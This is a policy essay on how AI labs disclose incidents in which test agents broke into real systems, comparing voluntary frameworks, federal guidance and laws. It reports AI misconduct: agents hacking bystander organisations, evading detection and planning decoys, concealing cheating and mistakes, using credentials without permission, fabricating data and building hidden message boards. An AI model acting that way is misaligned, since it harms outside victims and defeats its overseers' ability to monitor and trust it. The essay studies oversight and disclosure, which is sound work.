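Accounts from two labs can also reveal more together than either does alone. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) describes an OpenAI incident in which a model broke into a website that shared a name with the target in Irregular's test. A shared name had also led Claude to a real company in Anthropic's first incident, and Martin does not report whether the two victims were the same. Each further detail from either lab, such as the date or the type of business, would make the victim or victims easier to identify.

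Public disclosure may hurt small organisations most. In their LSE article, Mitra and Ransbotham wrote that weaker, poorer or less sophisticated parts of a population may bear more of the harm from disclosure. Models that break in through weak passwords are likely to hit such organisations, which may have no security team to act on a warning before the incident becomes public.

These concerns are reasons to delay publication, redact details, and ask victims what they want, but they are a weak reason for permanent silence. Some victims choose to go public, as Hugging Face did. A victim that wants to stay anonymous may still want other companies to learn from what happened. The lab can't settle the matter alone because it also benefits from the victim's privacy. The same transcript may expose both the victim's weak password and the lab's poor supervision. An outside evaluator who has read the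 full transcript could check whether the redactions protect the victim rather than the lab. METR's planned review of Anthropic's incidents would allow this.

The case for saying less to protect testing firms and their clients is weaker. Martin asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only companies affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details". The spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant misconfigurations or undisclosed incidents. The firm did not answer when also asked whether it was investigating additional incidents.

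A testing firm may owe its clients confidentiality, and it is reasonable to finish an investigation before describing its results. However, Irregular's clients include the AI labs whose models attacked bystander organisations and entered their systems. If another client's model had attacked somebody, the victim might still be unaware, as Anthropic's victims had been.

If Irregular had said how many other clients were affected without naming them, even a count of one would have sent journalists to each lab that had said nothing, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. Irregular could instead tell every client privately what had gone wrong and ask each to check its own runs. That would protect potential victims better than a public count, though outsiders would have to take the firm's word that it had contacted its clients.

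### Trade secrets and competition law

Labs also withhold information because it has commercial value. Charnock and colleagues write that the share of computing power a company devotes to its internal models, for example, could reveal its research strategy. Competitors might also learn of a new model long before its release, or discover a use for AI that they had not thought of. Charnock and colleagues also warn that news of one lab's progress in automating its research could push its rivals to hurry.

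Incident reports can reveal more than a lab intends. In their July accounts, both labs revealed that they had unreleased models. Test designs are also sensitive. If a lab publishes the full transcript of a hacking task, developers may train later models on the solution. The task would then no longer measure what those models can work out for themselves, and the lab or its vendor would have to write a new task.

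Pustozerova and colleagues warn that if the law requires a company to report incidents, an attacker might break in solely to make it publish confidential information. They propose separating what a company records from what it discloses. The company should keep extensive logs, because investigators can't reconstruct an agent's actions without them, but it needs to report only part of what they contain.

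Most of what other labs needed to know about the July incidents was not commercially sensitive. They needed to know that the sandbox had a live connection and that the models kept attacking when they could not reach their target, but not how Anthropic trained its internal model or how well that model performed on other tasks. Protecting trade secrets justifies omitting the training and performance details, but it does not justify omitting the search method.

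Another problem is that antitrust laws forbid competitors from coordinating in ways that reduce competition, and lawyers often warn companies against sharing sensitive information with rivals. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that the law should not stand in the way of legitimate cybersecurity information sharing, because technical information about threats is very different from prices or business plans. The statement sets out the agencies' policy, so it does not stop a private company from suing.

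Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the Act gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share information about vulnerabilities and threats with the government or each other. It also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange such information for cybersecurity purposes.

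The Act's future is uncertain. Congress originally set it to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again in early 2026, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the current expiry date as 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a legal definition of AI. By early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a procedural vote failed in July. A coalition of 35 business associations told congressional leaders in a letter on 1 November that the speed of sharing depends on the "legal certainty" the Act provides.

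Even if Congress renews the Act, it may not cover everything that labs would want to discuss. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Those terms would easily cover the internet address from which an agent attacked and a rule for detecting the attack. They less clearly cover a test's instructions or a model's reasoning about whether its target was real, both of which were central to Anthropic's incidents.

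The antitrust worry applies mainly to private exchanges between rivals. Publishing an account carries less risk because no competitor gets special access, and a lab that accepted Anthropic's invitation would only be searching its own records. The risk would grow if labs met privately and agreed to delay their releases or stop hiring a particular testing firm. Anyone who prefers confidential sharing to publication therefore has to address antitrust more carefully. One way is to have each lab report to a government body or an independent evaluator, which can pass on the technical lessons without the business plans.

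### Misleading comparisons

A lab that searches carefully for incidents may look worse than one that searches poorly or not at all. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have 100,000 comparable runs. Lab A's models caused four incidents, and its search finds three of them. Lab B's models caused 12, but its search finds only one in six, so it reports two. Lab A therefore publishes a rate of about one incident per 33,000 runs, and Lab B publishes one per 50,000. Lab B appears safer, although it had three times as many incidents.

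Publishing the number of runs doesn't correct this, because the error comes from the incidents each search missed. The labs would also need to estimate the share of incidents their searches catch. Dividing Lab A's three reports by three-quarters gives four incidents, and dividing Lab B's two by one-sixth gives 12, which puts the labs in the right order.

The denominator can also mislead. Anthropic's July figures give one incident for every 47,000 runs. After finding a fourth incident, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking, logs from training environments and records of agents working under other agents. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, and the search found no further case of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower than the first.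 The rate fell because the company had added a vast number of records in which a break-in was much less likely and had switched from counting runs to counting transcripts, not because anything had become safer.

Anthropic gave both totals with some explanation of what they covered, and it did not present the lower rate as an improvement, though a less careful company easily could. Labs should therefore report separate figures for hacking tests with a possible internet connection, since readers can learn very little about those tests from a rate for "all transcripts".

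Unfair comparisons could also discourage labs from looking. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to disclose publicly may lead developers to avoid examining their own practices too closely, for fear of finding something they would have to publish. This is a serious objection to requiring invited labs to publish. It may also explain why Anthropic's request is vague, since a lab can more readily agree to search if it hasn't promised to publish what it finds. But a lab that doesn't search can't warn anyone harmed by the incidents it would have found. Reporting confidentially to an evaluator would remove some of the fear, as the paper suggests, and someone outside the company would still know the result.

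The company that issues the invitation may also benefit from it. After Anthropic asked other labs to run the same review, any lab that stayed silent seemed to have something to explain. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* ends its headline with the question "Real worry or marketing?" The suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic's post also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

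Charnock and colleagues describe a related habit they call "marginal risk arguments," in which a developer points to a competitor's weaker practices to argue that its own are good enough. An invitation can supply material for such arguments. If other labs search and find worse incidents, the inviting lab looks better without having improved anything. If they refuse, it can say it was the only one to look.

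A mixed motive doesn't make the request a bad one, however. If a competitor's models broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would be better off knowing, even if the search that found the break-in began as a publicity exercise. Anthropic could also have limited the advantage by making its request in a separate statement, without the comparison with OpenAI, or by asking METR to propose a common method and collect the results. Labs would have less reason to suspect a rival's motives if the request came from an organisation that doesn't sell models.

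### A short public account and a fuller private one

Charnock and colleagues recommend a high-level public report, with sensitive parts redacted, and a more detailed private report for regulators or independent evaluators such as METR. They point out that auditors in other industries already handle confidential documents through secure channels. Some facts could also become public after a short delay. The paper is about how labs use and supervise their internal models and covers incidents only in passing, but this way of reporting suits incidents well.

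There is some evidence that confidential access can be useful. The paper reports that David Rein, an outside researcher from METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic would have been foolish to publish the system's workings just to get this criticism, because attackers could have read them too.

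Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying a report's detail depending on whether it is for the public, someone trying to reproduce the incident, or a court. They prefer standard categories to narrative, with each category broad enough to contain a fair number of reports so that nobody can identify a single company.

Totals alone may not protect a company. Suppose a public database gives a total only when a category contains at least five reports. A company could file four false reports in a rare category and see a total of five appear. It would then know that another company has had such an incident, and with only a handful of leading labs in the industry, it may be able to guess which one. To prevent this, the database's managers would have to check who was filing reports or make small random changes to the totals.

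If labs applied these ideas to incidents like those of July, they might divide the information in this way.

| Information | Who gets it first | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, when, and the general cause | Victims and regulator | A short account soon afterwards |
| Search method, systems covered and number of runs | Evaluator, including the exact monitoring rules | Everything except those rules |
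| Names of victims | The victims themselves and the regulator | Names only if the victims agree |
| Full transcripts and logs | Evaluator; each victim gets the part about itself | Redacted transcripts by a fixed date |
| Signs of the intrusion that defenders can look for | Known victims and the services involved | The same signs, if there may be unknown victims |
| Flaws in other companies' software | The software's maker | Details once a patch is available |
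| Unreleased models and test designs | Evaluator, under a confidentiality agreement | The kind of model and the kind of test |

A drawback of this division is that standard categories fit poorly with what OpenAI's August report revealed. A form with boxes for "software flaw" and "unauthorised internet access" would have recorded how the models got out, but probably not the message board or the decision to let the test continue. People who design a form can only provide boxes for the failures they expect, so a short narrative should go with the categories, even if it makes the company easier to identify.

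A short summary also gives its author a lot of control over how an incident looks. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin noticed that this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its model had gone to "extensive lengths" to publish the malicious package. He could make the comparison only because Anthropic had described those lengths, including the model's failed attempts to get money for a phone number. If each company had published only one paragraph, readers would have had little reason to question Irregular's description.

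Charnock and colleagues accept that, for now, labs will decide which facts are too sensitive to publish. They also concede that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to a company's models and systems, and that a developer could understate its risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record can embarrass the company later. That seems optimistic if only the company holds the evidence that would contradict the record. An evaluator with full access is a better safeguard, provided it can say publicly when a summary is misleading.

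Limited disclosure of software flaws normally ends in publication. In their LSE article, Mitra and Ransbotham note that without public pressure, limited disclosure may hide how urgent a repair is. Confidential reports about AI incidents also need to be published eventually. Anthropic released the PyPI transcript weeks later than it had promised. If labs set a fixed publication date and had to explain publicly why they missed it, a temporary restriction would be less likely to become permanent.

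Giving the public a paragraph and the regulator the full file can easily leave out other labs. A competitor that wants to search its own records would see only what the public sees. It needs the search method, the systems covered and the number of runs, and these details reveal little about victims, defences or unreleased models. Anthropic published an outline of its wider search in September without naming any victim, and it could have described its first search the same way in July.

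## The case for reporting rules in place of voluntary choice

A lab that gives the public a summary and an evaluator the full file still decides whether to report an event. It decides after something has gone wrong, when it has the most to lose by speaking. Supporters of reporting rules want the terms settled before anyone knows which company will next have to follow them.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued in September that legislators should expand existing laws so that the public would hear about the next incident, whichever company it came from. Reuters had just reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes Johnston as saying that "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

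Members of Congress had already found that a company can decline a request. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission, however, confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked publicly whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, which makes the contrast less clear. OpenAI may have sent it only after journalists started asking.

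In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, provide a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also called for mandatory independent auditing and oversight, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. Auditing goes further than a duty to report, since an auditor might find incidents that the lab had missed or misjudged. According to Hoefer, the AI governance think tank GovAI wants reporting schemes to cover near-misses and to encourage early, candid reports.

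Part of the argument for rules comes from OpenAI itself. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki because the episode was not a security incident and the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October that the company supported reporting rules in legislation or regulation.

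Slides from a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body. A company can file such a notice without any other lab learning anything from it, so a reporting law would not necessarily replace Anthropic's invitation.

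Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, beginning with its policy goal. Existing rules for AI labs differ most in what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it and whether the public sees it.

### Three clocks

A reporting deadline means little unless we know when it starts. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. According to Hoefer, the case shows that an incident involves at least three time intervals. The useful ones for comparing rules are from the event to its detection, from detection to notification, and from notification to publication.

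The model sent the tip on 18 July. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days, until 28 September. Anthropic told the police in early October. The department criticised what it described as a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

In October, Anthropic also disclosed that the model that submitted a real US visa form instead of a practice copy had done so 20 times, in May and August. All 20 applications were incomplete. The State Department said it had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, but the public learned of it about five months after the first application.

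OpenAI's slowest known notification concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. OpenAI identified the breach in August, in a retrospective review it began after the Hugging Face attack, and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the method. Lehane said the review involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, but conceded that the company "should have been a lot faster".

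| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest July case | About three months | 3 days | 3 days |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 7 days after the attack ended | A day at most | A day at most |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 3 to 10 days | About a week at most |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | About a month at most |

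The table gives ranges because the companies or the press gave some dates only as "August" or "early October". The Medicare row also relies on TechRadar's count of 84 days from breach to notification, which puts the breach on 18 June.

In all four cases, the period before the lab knew anything had happened was the longest wait, or very probably the longest. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that wait. It would not have shortened the 72 days in Philadelphia, and it never starts for a lab that never searches its records. Deadlines could have helped in Australia. A five-day limit would have forced OpenAI to write sooner, whichever day in August it found the breach. A 15-day limit would have done so if OpenAI found the breach before 26 August.

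Labs can shorten the time between an incident and its discovery only by monitoring their agents better or searching their old records sooner. Anthropic asked for such a search in its invitation. Supporters of mandatory reporting would therefore do well to require monitoring or regular searches too, as Blumenthal's auditors might.

### The rules OpenAI set for itself

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports and its own procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company defines misalignment broadly as behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards* lists unauthorised use, bypassing safeguards, colluding with other models and concealing information among the cases it covers.

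Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case. Staff from the safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three publication tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The track for complex cases has no fixed timetable.

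OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track with no timetable. The Medicare breach probably would have too, because OpenAI says cases involving third parties may take longer for security and legal reasons. The short targets therefore apply mainly to events inside the company, where delay harms outsiders least. OpenAI has committed to publishing complex cases that meet its criteria, but without a deadline, nobody could say that such a report was late.

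Two of the first six reports concerned the summaries a model writes so that it can continue a long task. In one, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries, and one summary told the agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol used summaries to hide mistakes from the user while it was still in training.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes the other four. A model looking for earnings figures used an exposed key to an online service without permission, failed to get the figures and made them up. Another worked out the correct answer to a question about lakes, then uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as its source. Some models used a software repository as a message board. Others put files on a public hosting site during a task that allowed only local files.

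Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have discovered these cases, and a law that requires reports only after death or major damage would probably never cover them. But another developer could use them to check its own models for the same behaviour. These cases are the best argument for a rule that a lab sets for itself, because such a rule can cover behaviour that legislators have not thought of and sends the report straight to the public, including other labs.

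The six cases also show how long OpenAI took to disclose incidents before it had a timetable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the citation case to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates its discovery to 25 May 2026, so seven months passed before OpenAI noticed it and nearly four more before OpenAI published it. Even the case OpenAI found on 9 August took more than five weeks to appear, about twice as long as the 12-day target would allow. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

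OpenAI said that the six cases were not a complete account of those it knew about and should not be used to judge how often such behaviour occurs. Readers know that 27 summaries were affected, for example, but not how many the model wrote. More seriously, OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish. It said it would favour transparency when a case's significance is uncertain and planned to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until it does, Johnston's objection to leaving the choice to the company still applies, although the framework makes that choice faster and more orderly.

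### Federal guidance and a White House demand

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices they had developed for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order directed agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

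The practices introduce the concept of a control incident, in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not it affects any outsider. Unlike the computer system targeted in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the AI system is the source of a control incident. Actions that an attacker induces, for instance by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, do not count as the primary cause.

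The July incidents appear to fit this definition. A lab might argue that Claude was following instructions, since Anthropic told it to break into a target and said the environment was a simulation. But the definition includes implicit limits, and nobody at Anthropic intended an attack on a real company. The agencies' own examples, listed in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, also include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, which describes the open connection well.

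Under the practices, a lab should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the agent's final target. It should also share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the intrusion, and share lessons with other model developers, testing firms and infrastructure providers. These practices are the closest of the rules compared here to Anthropic's invitation. A lab that followed them after a fault at Irregular would have told the other companies that might be affected, though each would still have to decide whether to search its own records.

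Under the voluntary practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA, a lab should meet any legal duties and then send information about control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. The last practice, as paraphrased in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, calls for sharing details with the public "where appropriate, as early as feasible". That wording lets a reluctant company delay public disclosure or decide against it.

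In TechRadar, an executive of the security company Mitiga complains that the agencies wrote for labs and left out the organisations that agents break into. The document does neglect advice on how those organisations should defend themselves. The complaint is weaker on disclosure, because several of the document's practices concern what labs should tell victims.

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage quickly. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for labs to report incidents to federal officials, so the demand came before labs had a settled way to comply with it.

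"Immediately" also doesn't specify how sure a lab must be that an incident has occurred before reporting it. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents at once. OpenAI promised to alert Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but gave no time limit. Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others "just want to know as soon as we know".

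Voluntary guidance may become harder to ignore over time. National Law Review expects it to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and court cases, where a lawyer could ask why a lab had not followed it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guide and examine what AI incident reports need to contain.

### What existing laws require

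California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

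New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. Amendments brought the act close to California's law, so its shorter deadline will apply to a broadly similar set of events.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The exact deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for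 other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Press accounts differ because each gives only some of these deadlines. Nolan mentions two and 15 days, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* mentions five and 15.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public | A report on each chosen case |
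| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near-misses | As early as feasible for public details | Victims, NIST and the NSA | Details where appropriate |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design | Undecided |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or vast damage | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
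| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | State office | Yearly reports from the office |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and national authorities | Nothing by default |

Companies can legally ignore the reporting rules that cover the widest range of incidents. The American laws are binding, but they cover only events so severe that a lab could hardly hide them.

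### The July incidents under California and EU law

OpenAI and Anthropic both train models large enough for SB 53 to apply, so the first question is whether any of the July events was a critical safety incident. The law recognises four kinds. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody accessed the weights in July, and nobody was hurt. Another is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Loss of control arguably happened in July, but it didn't injure or kill anyone.

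Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts as a critical safety incident. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision is the kind of conduct the law covers, but the known damage in July was far below the threshold.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It applies even if no one is hurt. Anthropic's July account describes no deception of that sort. The case for including the behaviour of OpenAI's agents is stronger. The letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, which cites METR's investigation, describes agents that coordinated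 to avoid detection and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. ExploitGym tests hacking skill and was not designed to elicit deception. The remaining question is whether the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which OpenAI would have been the first to judge.

Johnston told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is right about Anthropic's three incidents and probably right about Hugging Face, though a regulator could argue over the last category.

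If SB 53 had applied, both companies would have published before their reports to the state were due. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July and published on 21 July, two weeks before its 4 August deadline. Anthropic identified its incidents by 24 July and published on 30 July, ahead of a deadline of 8 August. The Office of Emergency Services would have kept any report confidential, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The public would have had to wait for the first yearly summary, in which the office must combine the incidents and remove identifying details.

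European law comes closer to covering the July events, but its coverage depends on the model. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and it generally excludes research and testing before release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but OpenAI's research prototype was never meant for release, and neither company has said that Anthropic's unnamed internal model was on sale in Europe. A provider could plausibly argue that the reporting duty didn't cover an attack by an unreleased model, even though the law is about the most capable systems.

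If the Act covers the model, the provider must then decide whether the incident was serious. The Act's definition refers to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of credentials and a few internal datasets may not meet this definition unless the data included personal information. But the code sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions cyberattacks, so its drafters seem to have had events like the Hugging Face intrusion in mind. Whether Anthropic's PyPI incident, in which malicious software ran on 15 systems, was serious is arguable. Its third incident, a break-in to a single application, is the hardest to call serious.

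A five-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 25 July, counting from 20 July, and Anthropic by 29 July, the day before it published. If the breach was serious, Anthropic therefore owed the AI Office a report before it told the public. Anthropic mentioned no report to any government body in its July post, but it may have made one.

The public would not have seen either report because, as The Next Web points out, the code sends reports to the AI Office and national authorities. In the wiki case, journalists learned from the Commission that a report existed, but not its date. Both companies' voluntary accounts told the public more than California or the EU would have required. A law can set a minimum for labs that would otherwise say nothing, but California required almost nothing for the July incidents.

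### Objections to fixed rules

Critics of mandatory reporting doubt that legislators can define the right events. In a markup of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. The institute expects the same trouble with "critical safety incident", and it notes that the proposal leaves the missing measurements for a federal centre to develop later with the firms it would measure.

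In the wiki episode, agents filled a dormant website with their own posts, which according to The Next Web fitted none of the EU code's categories cleanly. The categories in California's law are fairly clear but leave out most of what has gone wrong so far. A broad definition such as the control incident would catch far more, but would lead to arguments over which actions are "significant". Legislators could penalize only failures to report a short list of grave events, and collect reports of the rest, including near-misses, under gentler terms. Aviation regulators do something similar when they waive penalties for people who report mistakes.

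The cost to small firms is a weaker objection, at least to current laws. Hardly any small company can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly income from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But laws that apply only to large developers exempt other firms that matter, such as Irregular, which ran the environments behind all three of Anthropic's July incidents. A narrow rule requiring testing firms to warn their clients would cost little and would alert several labs at once.

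Lawyers may also write a mandatory report with a lawsuit in mind and remove every useful admission, leaving engineers at other labs little to learn from it. There is a hint of this in National Law Review, which advises companies to run investigations and write after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve privilege, the right to keep some communications with lawyers out of court.

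That advice, however, concerns entirely voluntary practices. Lawyers will review any disclosure that could lead to a lawsuit against the company, whether it is voluntary or required by law. A law can at least require particular facts that are hard to write vaguely, such as the dates on all three clocks. It can also restrict how courts and regulators use a report, which no company can do on its own.

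Fixed deadlines also create a risk that a lab will report before it understands what happened. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack changed considerably within a month. The EU code addresses this with an initial report, regular updates and a final report, and SB 53 allows a developer to amend what it filed. Either arrangement seems better than waiting until the lab is confident, which in the Medicare case meant a delay of at least ten days after OpenAI had identified the breach.

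### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislators have produced several competing bills. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

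The draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt, or block, some state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could include the existing state laws for frontier developers, which contain the reporting duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also provides for whistleblower protection and independent verification. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought it the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written.

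*The Frontier Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives, would change what triggers a report. Its list of critical safety incidents resembles California's, but it includes loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights even if no one is injured. That difference could bring the July incidents within the law, depending on how broadly regulators read "loss of control". Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced a separate bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, also in the House, under which certain developers would report to the Secretary of Commerce.

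In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately among members of Congress. According to Business Today's report on the story, *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would have to report the most serious imminent risks within 72 hours. The bill would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Baker Botts describes the pre-emption in the same way. The claim that Anthropic's draft would displace state reporting duties is therefore well supported, but the draft would also replace them with a federal duty.

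Anthropic's public reply dealt with other parts of the draft bill. A spokesperson told AFP that the draft would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require testing, transparency and independent evaluation. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*, which carries these remarks, says the draft contradicts Anthropic's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". That statement allowed for pre-emption by a strong federal law, so the draft does not strictly contradict it, though it is fair to ask whether this law would be strong enough. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

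In early November the draft was still private and at an early stage, and Congress was considering it alongside competing proposals. Its effect on incident reporting depends largely on how it defines a critical incident. Baker Botts says the bill draws on the language of California's recent laws. If it also adopts SB 53's definition, Anthropic would have had no duty to report its July incidents to the Commerce Department, and no state could have required Anthropic to report them either.

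## Whether other labs looked, and what prompted them

No law in force in July 2026 clearly required an AI lab to search its old test records, so Anthropic's competitors could ignore its invitation to do so. By 18 September, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their own models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. At least OpenAI and Google had learned of the incidents from Irregular rather than by searching their records. Irregular told OpenAI a day before Anthropic published the invitation.

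### Who reported, and when

The table covers four developers and two organisations that test other companies' models: METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Organisation | Date of incident | Date it learned | Date public | Who made it public | Review method | Runs searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Search of its own transcripts and logs | 141,006 |
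| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | Not given | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI | Irregular's investigation | Not given |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI | Security alert, then a scan and manual reading of every run | 122 |
| Meta | Not given | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | The Information, then Meta | Not given | Not given |
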